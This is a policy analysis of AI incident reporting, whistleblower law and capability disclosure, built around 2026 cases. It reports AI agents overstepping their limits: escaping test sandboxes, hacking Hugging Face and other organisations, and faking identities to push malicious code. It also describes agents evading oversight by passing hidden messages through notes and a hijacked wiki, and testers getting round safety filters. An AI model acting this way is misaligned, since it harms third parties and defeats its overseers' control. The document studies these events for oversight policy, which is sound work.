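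A legal duty to report would more plausibly have helped inside the company. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not have the same information as the team that saw the activity in May. The duty would have made somebody write down what happened in May, and managers and lawyers would have had to read it. The responders on July 5 might then have recognised a message board that was almost eight weeks old and had already helped agents reach the internet, and they might have kept the tests switched off. This is speculative, but it requires less of the state than the other route.

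OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules of its own. Responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also says that its present monitors, which read the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had these monitors before July but was not running them on the evaluations involved. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after the incident. Even if the estimate is right, the warning would have been much shorter than 25 days.

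In May, staff saw a note asking for a missing file and saw that an environment meant to have no internet access had some. The internet access would make the better trigger for a duty to report near misses, because an engineer can recognize the problem at once, while the note is not alarming in itself.

### Europe's reports

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face events to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

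Article 55's reporting duty applies only once a provider has placed a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Sol's involvement probably makes the duty much easier to apply. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, although the break-in would have been almost as serious. California's law does cover unreleased models, but it applies to very few of the things they might do.

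The date of a second European report is not public. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Reuters established that the company's leadership had known for weeks. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later confirmed that an incident report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay".

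It is unclear whether the EU Code of Practice's five-day reporting period for cybersecurity breaches or its 15-day period for serious harm ever began, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which obligation the report was meant to satisfy or whether the agents were running on a released model.

### Who found the other incidents

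On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a public-facing portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had been accessed. Information Age reported in November that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that this had taken too long. The reporting duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because they require developers to report to their own regulators and not to the organisation whose system an agent has entered.

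In September OpenAI also announced that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had found only access to public information and no evidence of a compromise. On the same day Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The outside lab had found the more worrying event, though it attributed the agents to OpenAI only tentatively.

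Such behaviour probably began before the first note in May. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an academic review of the year's incidents, cites an independent laboratory's finding that as early as March, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks were probing public data providers for weaknesses when the normal way of getting the data failed.

Anthropic's cases came out because OpenAI's did. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the California hearing that the review had found three cases. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open. The models used basic techniques to get into the systems of three real organisations, whose names closely resembled those of the fictional organisations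 in the exercise.

Lemieux and Abouzeid count four such incidents at Anthropic, including one in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. The search described in August had found only three of them, even though Anthropic had the records and knew what kind of event it was looking for. A reporting duty that begins at discovery can do little about incidents that a developer overlooks.

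Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The security startup Irregular had run both companies' tests, and it linked Meta's case to the fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A channel for sharing near misses between developers might have helped the other companies avoid similar incidents once one had found the problem, if somebody had noticed the first case in time.

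When OpenAI confirmed the wiki case, it said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. By October 16, its published list of cases of misbehaving agents had grown to 19, most of them from May or June, according to an October report in Fortune. That is far more than it had disclosed under any law, but the company decided what to include and when.

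| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned | Delay from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between OpenAI's agents | From May 12 | OpenAI staff, in late May | Early August | About 12 weeks |
| Google's test intrusions | May | Unclear; a newspaper's inquiry prompted disclosure | After Meta's disclosure | More than 2 months |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Early September | At least 3 months |
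| Medicare portal | June 18 | Probably OpenAI | September | At least 75 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 10–13 | Hugging Face | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 6 days; 11 days |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | Before its log review | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | First three by August 10 | Unclear |
| Meta's test intrusion | Unclear | Unclear | By August 10 | Unclear |
| Education Department website | Unclear | Transluce | September | Unclear |

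Of the five incidents with a known delay, the public learned soonest about the one the victim discovered. The other four took two months or more to become public.

### What a record of disclosed events leaves out

The table includes only events that were noticed and made public. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who analysed 18 incidents, accept that their record has the same two limits and do not use it to estimate how often agents behave like this. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean that nothing had happened there. Meta disclosed its case within weeks, and Google's intrusions had already taken place when the warning was published.

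The selection of incidents probably makes the delays look shorter than they are, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. The longer an incident stays hidden, the more likely it is to be missing. Known incidents also tend to be conspicuous, such as a break-in that the victim detects or a wiki with 18,000 strange posts.

Counting incidents by company is even less informative. OpenAI's total is high partly because it went back through its records and published what it found. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never reread them, would report fewer incidents but might well be more dangerous.

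The UK AI Security Institute provides one of the few figures with a known denominator. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in late July the institute ran 122 tests with internet access deliberately switched on, using agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). In one case they created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The rate applies to those tasks and models and is weak evidence about ordinary use. But unlike the rest of the record, it doesn't depend on what a company chose to publish.

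### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed the law's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, and had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

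OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and nobody has shown that the wiki contained anything confidential. The warnings of late May, June 27 and July 5 mostly concerned agents getting around OpenAI's own controls, with no risk to a third party's confidential information.

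A regulator might read "could" broadly enough to cover any agent that escapes onto the internet, since the agent might go on to attack someone. On a more natural reading, the amendment would have required a report about what happened in July, but none during the 25 days when a warning was possible. The monitoring requirement might have achieved more, because OpenAI had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the break-in.

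The broad triggers that Arnold and Llerena propose fit the facts better, since they would cover the internet access of May 26. Arnold and Llerena would also let the responsible agency adjust the definition as it learns and investigate when a report has too little detail. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have been more useful in May than a reporting form.

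OpenAI's request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, when it was doubtful that changes could pass in time, and there is no sign that they did. In September, Mission Local still described a law that covered neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the later incidents, and mentioned only calls to strengthen it. SB 53 requires the state to revisit the law every year, so the legislature will have other chances to change it. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so developers would probably not have to report a repeat of the events of May under those states' laws either.

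## Why incidents go unreported and what changes that

A developer that discovers an incident can report it, or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. If it cares only about money, it gains by reporting when

*p* × *S* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the authorities would find out about a hidden incident, *S* is the sanction for hiding it, and *C* is the extra cost of reporting it. *C* includes the cost of lawyers' time, officials' questions, lawsuits and lost customers, minus what the company would expect to lose in these ways if it stayed silent, since the incident might come out anyway. A government that wants more reports can raise *p* or *S*, or lower *C*.

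### What silence costs under each law

Suppose Larkfield now has $50 billion in annual revenue, a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming to light, and reporting it would cost an extra $20 million. These figures are invented, but the penalties below are the real statutory maximums. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to report an incident, and only the attorney general can seek it. Wilson Sonsini gives the New York and Illinois maximums as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the EU limit as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

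| Law | Maximum penalty for Larkfield | Expected penalty (30%) | Cheaper choice if reporting costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.3 million | Hiding, by $19.7 million |
| New York or Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | Hiding, by $19.7 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | Hiding, by $19.1 million |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | $450 million | Reporting, by $430 million |

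Under California's cap, better detection would not change Larkfield's choice, because even if discovery were certain, the penalty would be a twentieth of the cost of reporting. Under the EU's cap, a 1.3% chance of discovery is enough to make reporting cheaper than not reporting.

California's maximum penalty was $10 million until late amendments cut it to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The cut doesn't affect Larkfield's decision, because the expected penalty under the old maximum would have been $3 million, still far below $20 million. The maximum would have to be about $67 million to change the decision. One cover-up could involve several violations, since SB 53 also penalises misleading statements and failures to follow the company's own safety framework, but it would take 67 violations at $1 million each to reach that amount.

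The European figure overstates the threat. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it doesn't have to impose the maximum. A fine of 5% of the maximum, or $75 million, would reduce the expected penalty to $22.5 million, only slightly more than the cost of reporting. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Wilson Sonsini says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", so a company could reasonably expect to discuss a problem with the office before being fined.

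The comparison also leaves out the scandal that follows a failed cover-up. If exposure cost Larkfield another $70 million in lost business, the expected loss from hiding the incident in California would rise to $21.3 million, and reporting would be slightly cheaper. SB 53 may therefore work mainly through reputation, by making an embarrassing omission illegal too, though the threat still depends on a fair chance of discovery.

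### Leniency for those who report

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard economic argument for reducing fines for offenders who report themselves. In its model, people decide whether to do something harmful, knowing that an enforcer may catch and fine them. If the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected fine is $3 million, and people commit the offence only if they gain more than that. If the enforcer then fines anyone who confesses just under $3 million, offenders will confess because it is slightly cheaper than the expected fine. The offence still costs them almost exactly what it did before, so it is hardly more tempting.

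Deterrence therefore stays the same while enforcement becomes cheaper, since nobody has to track down the people who have confessed. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they face a known fine instead of a gamble. The economist Robert Innes pointed out in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that offenders who confess can also start repairing the damage immediately. For AI incidents this may matter more than the savings, since early reports are meant to stop something worse.

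There is some evidence that leniency encourages disclosure. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study is observational, but it suggests that leniency needs a credible threat of enforcement to work.

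Several of the model's assumptions fail for frontier developers:

- **Offenders know what they have done.** Anthropic found its own test intrusions only when it searched old logs after OpenAI's disclosure. A company can't confess to something it has not noticed.
- **The enforcer can find offenders unaided.** SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's logs, so discovery depends on victims, journalists and employees, and partly on which records the company keeps.
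- **The fine is the main cost of confessing.** Most of Larkfield's $20 million would go on lawsuits and lost customers, which California cannot waive.
- **A confession leaves the rules unchanged.** In an industry of a few companies, one report might lead to stricter regulation for all of them. Arnold and Llerena also expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

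The model also fits SB 53 poorly because it has the state reduce the punishment for the harmful act, whereas SB 53 mostly punishes failure to report the act, so the state has little punishment to reduce. The main exception is a report that reveals that the developer broke its own safety framework, a separate violation that could cost it another $1 million. SB 53 does not reduce this penalty for developers that report themselves. Adding such a clause would be sensible, but a waiver worth at most $1 million would do little to offset a $20 million cost. The EU can offer far more, since it could promise not to impose a $1.5 billion fine.

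California would probably achieve more by lowering the cost of reporting. If strict confidentiality reduced that cost for Larkfield from $20 million to $200,000, the present expected penalty of $300,000 would make reporting cheaper than not reporting.

### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood when to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

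The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports instead. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details, and then remove anything that identifies the person. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident and did not show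 a lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if it is safe. But we don't know what share of their mistakes they report, because nobody knows the total. It is also hard to say how much the system has made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

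Confidentiality will be much harder to achieve for AI developers than for pilots, since NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. More companies probably qualify now, but rivals could still guess the source of almost any detailed report. Confidentiality can keep an incident out of the newspapers, which may prevent some lawsuits and lost sales, but it offers little protection from competitors who read the reports.

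None of the AI laws fully reproduces the separation between NASA and the FAA. California comes fairly close, since Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general brings the cases. But SB 53 does not bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Illinois will require developers to send reports directly to the attorney general. In the EU, the AI Office both receives reports and investigates.

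Fully separating reporting from enforcement may be wrong for the worst incidents, because someone with the power to act needs to hear of them quickly. In aviation, operators must report accidents to federal investigators, and the immunity that comes with reporting to NASA does not apply. A similar division could work for AI, with serious incidents going to a regulator and near misses going to a body that cannot punish anyone. That body could pass on lessons without the commercially sensitive details. For example, it could warn companies to check that an outside testing partner has actually cut off internet access.

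### How much doctors and hospitals leave out

Researchers can measure under-reporting better in medicine because they can check patients' records for events that nobody reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported reactions with independent estimates of the true number. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, which implies about 17 reactions for each one reported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

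Vaccine reporting varies more. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System with rates from studies of medical records. The system captured 13% to 76% of anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) cases, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, the range was 12% to 64%. Both conditions are conspicuous and doctors know to look for them, so milder ones are probably reported less often.

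Fear of punishment doesn't explain most under-reporting of drug reactions. A reaction is usually not the prescriber's fault, and reporting it rarely gets the doctor into trouble. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2009) reviewed research on why doctors don't report. The belief that only severe reactions need reporting appeared in 95% of the studies, and reluctance to report a mere suspicion appeared in 72%.

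American hospitals' internal reporting systems have a similar problem. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that these systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not recognised most of the missing events as reportable. The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of events to report.

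These percentages do not carry over to AI companies, which have legal departments, detailed logs and far fewer events to consider, but the explanation probably does. Many incidents will go unreported because an engineer thinks they are minor or assumes that someone else has reported them, and neither a larger fine nor a promise of immunity will do much to change that. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet but did not recognize why it was important. A list of named events would help AI companies with this problem, as it would help hospitals.

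The medical studies also depend on an independent count of incidents, which AI regulators lack. An auditor could produce one by counting the reportable events in a random sample of a developer's agent logs, and then compare it with the reports on file. The audit would also make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered.

### Too many reports

Heavy penalties for failing to report can lead to too many reports. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face large fines if they miss one, while an unnecessary report costs them little. US financial businesses, including casinos and money transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023, roughly half of them from banks. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) shows that as the fine for a missed report rises, banks can start to report less and less suspicious transactions, until the reports no longer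 help investigators decide which cases to pursue. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

European fines are large enough to have this effect if the definition of an incident is vague. Suppose reporting a borderline event would cost Larkfield $100,000, another invented figure. If the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, Larkfield should report the event whenever the chance of receiving that fine for leaving it out is greater than 1 in 15,000. California is in no danger of a flood of reports at present, since its officials concluded that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

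One remedy is to ask for very little at first. When a full report would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or officials ask for one. The EU's NIS2 Directive already does something similar for cybersecurity in essential industries, requiring companies to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The four-item form under California's SB 53 would make a good first notice, but the law doesn't require a follow-up report.

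Requiring a short notice for every incident, and a full report only when officials ask for one, could save developers considerable time. If developers reported 200 incidents a year and a full report took 80 hours to write, full reports on all of them would take 16,000 hours. If each notice took one hour and officials asked for full reports on only one in ten, the total would be 1,800 hours. Officials should choose some of those notices at random, because companies would otherwise learn to make every incident sound unimportant.

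A short form reduces paperwork, which is probably a small part of the burden of reporting. If the first notice leads to lawsuits and headlines, its length hardly matters, and only confidentiality will make companies more willing to send it.

### Employees as a second channel

The state can also learn about an incident from the people who work on the model. SB 53 helps in two ways. First, it makes some failures to report illegal, so employees who report a suspected failure to the government are covered by California's general whistleblower law, which already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation. Second, it adds protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law.

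Covered employees may take such a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or Cal OES, the office that receives the company's own reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it. Every quarter they must inform officers and directors of the disclosures, except those the employee has accused.

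An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Shifting the burden of proof is valuable because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies.

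Lawyers disagree about how strong the protections are. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues describe them as robust in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. LawAI calls them a partial success and points out that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, 1% of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. LawAI expects employees who win in court to receive damages too. But *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and predicts litigation over what employees can claim.

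It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Earlier versions of the bill included them. San Francisco Public Press reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall key details of the last-minute changes when asked that November.

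The narrow reporting duty is the most serious limit on SB 53's whistleblower protections. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents on the internet in late May could hardly have accused the company of illegally failing to report it, because California's definition of a reportable incident almost certainly did not cover the event. To be protected otherwise, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a danger on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks. Connecticut and Illinois modeled similar protections on California's law. Connecticut's took effect on October 1, 2026, and Illinois's will follow in January.

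Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would suit that engineer better because it would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest current proposal. According to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees who suffer retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, where they could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages.

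Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. It appears to be the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If so, employees might gain federal protection but lose some of the protection that states now give them.

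Sayidali and colleagues want to strengthen all three proposals. Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for such laws, but their objections concern the bills' wording and are easy to check. One objection is that the bills make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but do not forbid companies to write one. An employee who doesn't know that the agreement is void, or can't afford to test it in court, will probably stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, treats the agreement itself as a violation, and one such case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

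Another objection is that the federal bills don't clearly forbid a company to retaliate by taking back an employee's shares. Employees of private AI companies often hold much of their wealth in company stock that they can sell only when the company allows it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. That equity was worth about 200 times California's maximum fine for retaliation. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bills that clearly forbids taking back shares in this way.

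Rewards could offset part of such a loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum penalty would be only $300,000.

The federal proposals also leave out people the company does not pay, such as academics and volunteers who test models. A developer can respond to an unwelcome finding by closing the tester's account, and independent researchers may also face a lawsuit. Protection against dismissal does not help them, so they would need a legal right to keep their access, or at least not to lose it because of what they found.

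## What developers disclose about capabilities, and to whom

Incident reports and whistleblowers mostly reveal what has already gone wrong, whereas developers can disclose capabilities before anything does. The public, California's emergency office, the EU's AI Office and the US federal government each receive some information about capabilities, but they receive different information at different times. None of them is sure to hear about a model when its developer starts using it.

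### Who receives what

The public relies mainly on model reports, such as the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. Leading developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legally requiring the largest companies to publish them, partly so that those companies could not stop doing so as models became more powerful.

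SB 53 created such a duty nearly three months later. The California law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

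The assessments follow the company's own safety framework, so a developer that doesn't test for an ability may have nothing to publish about it. The law also defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years.

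SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They file these summaries through Cal OES's incident-reporting portal every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and put in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read them. The office's yearly public report will cover incidents but not these summaries. The clause that lets Cal OES pass reports to the governor or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries either, so an alarming one could stay inside Cal OES. New York will require similar summaries from 2027.

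Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the European approach, in which developers disclose directly to the regulator. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and describe all their security measures. They must also describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers internal use, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out.

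The US government gets access to the model itself. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would provide their top models up to 30 days before release. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework, which concerns cybersecurity risks, with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to release the details. Outsiders therefore don't know which tests officials run or what result would lead them to object.

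| Recipient | What it receives | When | Models that stay inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Transparency report, often a system card | By release | Not covered |
| Cal OES | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Covered |
| EU AI Office | Model report under the Code of Practice | Normally by the time the model goes on the market | Unclear |
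| US government | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Apparently not covered |

### What to disclose about internal use

SB 53 does not specify what the summaries to Cal OES must contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They would ask these questions about any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or testing other models, even if the public can use the same model. This is sensible, because a released model with access to the company's training code can do damage that it could not do in a customer's chat window.

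A developer would disclose how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research and programming, and how much of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. Outsiders could then see a jump in ability before a model's release. In March 2026 the most valuable disclosure might have been one sentence saying that Anthropic was using a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. But such facts can reveal a company's research strategy, and figures on computing power could prompt rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only high-level figures and giving regulators the rest. Anthropic has already published a comparable figure, an estimate that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

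Disclosures about **usage** cover the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. This information helps a regulator estimate how far an error would spread. A faulty model that edits training code could pass the fault on to later models, whereas one that drafts emails would do less harm. Companies may be reluctant to disclose usage, because admitting that agents run unsupervised for days invites criticism and a new way of using them may be a trade secret. Anthropic disclosed that its staff widely used Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development, but that statement doesn't show how much of the model's work anyone checked.

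**Safety mitigations.** Outsiders may find weaknesses in a company's monitoring and controls that the company has missed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the filters. But describing a monitoring system can also help people evade it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually publish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but should send details of the safeguards that catch violations through secure channels. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might also obtain a company's report, and that companies should consider this when deciding what to redact.

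A disclosure about governance would explain who may use the company's internal models, which uses it forbids and how it reviews those rules. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. Outsiders can use that figure to judge whether one day was enough. But a company that must publish what it finds about its own practices may prefer not to examine them closely. It could also point to a rival with weaker rules to argue that its own are good enough.

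If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards apply, what share of changes to the training system gets expert review, and which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond. A published response plan would be similar to a pre-agreed red line, since anyone could later compare it with what the company did.

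Delaney and colleagues want each report to argue that the model is safe, which answers to a list of questions do not do by themselves. The report would examine whether the means, motive and opportunity for serious harm exist, both for a model that misbehaves on its own and for employees who misuse it. Anthropic could hardly have argued that Mythos Preview lacked the means for a cyberattack, so it would have had to rely on evidence about how the model tends to behave and how well monitoring would catch an attempt. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on lack of ability to stop holding as models improve.

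They would also have companies report misbehaviour observed during internal use, with a deliberately low threshold for including it. Such a report could have included the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May 2026, which California's incident law almost certainly did not cover.

### Why silence can look bad

Economic theory gives one reason to expect companies to disclose even when no law requires it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the hidden facts are very bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

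Suppose three developers offer models to a customer who cares about safety. With full information, the customer would pay $90 million for the safest model, $60 million for the middle one and $30 million for the least safe. The customer knows these values but not which developer has which model.

1. If all three developers stay silent, the customer pays each the average, $60 million.
2. The safest developer publishes its test results, because this raises its price to $90 million.
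3. The customer now knows that the two silent developers' models are worth $60 million and $30 million, and offers each $45 million.
4. The middle developer publishes too, and gets $60 million.
5. Only the least safe developer is still silent, so the customer knows which model it has and pays $30 million.

The least safe developer gains nothing by staying silent, since it would also get $30 million if it published.

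The process stops early if disclosure is costly. If publishing costs each developer $20 million because the results help its rivals, the safest developer still publishes and keeps $70 million. The middle one would keep only $40 million by publishing, so it stays silent and gets $45 million. The least safe developer also gets $45 million, which is $15 million more than its model is worth.

Disclosure also stops early if the customer doesn't know which developers have tested their models. Suppose publishing is free again, but there are three more developers that have never tested their models, which are worth $60 million on average. The safest and middle developers publish as before, and the least safe one stays silent. The customer can't distinguish it from the three untested ones, so the customer pays each of the four the average value of their models, (3 × 60 + 30) / 4 = $52.5 million. The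 least safe developer therefore gets $22.5 million more than its model is worth.

Outsiders usually know even less about an internal model, which only its developer uses. For six weeks, most people did not know that Mythos Preview was in use, so Anthropic's silence gave them no reason to be suspicious. An internal model also has no customers who could respond to silence by paying less. And a dangerous ability such as hacking may worry a regulator but impress an investor, so a company might advertise the ability while saying little about its safeguards. Voluntary disclosure will therefore probably be weakest for the models that outsiders most need to know about.

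### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

A law could make developers publish every result they have, but *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) showed that compulsory disclosure can discourage companies from testing at all.

In the example with six developers, a developer that hasn't tested its model receives $52.5 million. If it tests the model and can hide a bad result, it gets $90 million, $60 million or $52.5 million. If these outcomes are equally likely, the average is $67.5 million, so testing is worth up to $15 million to the developer.

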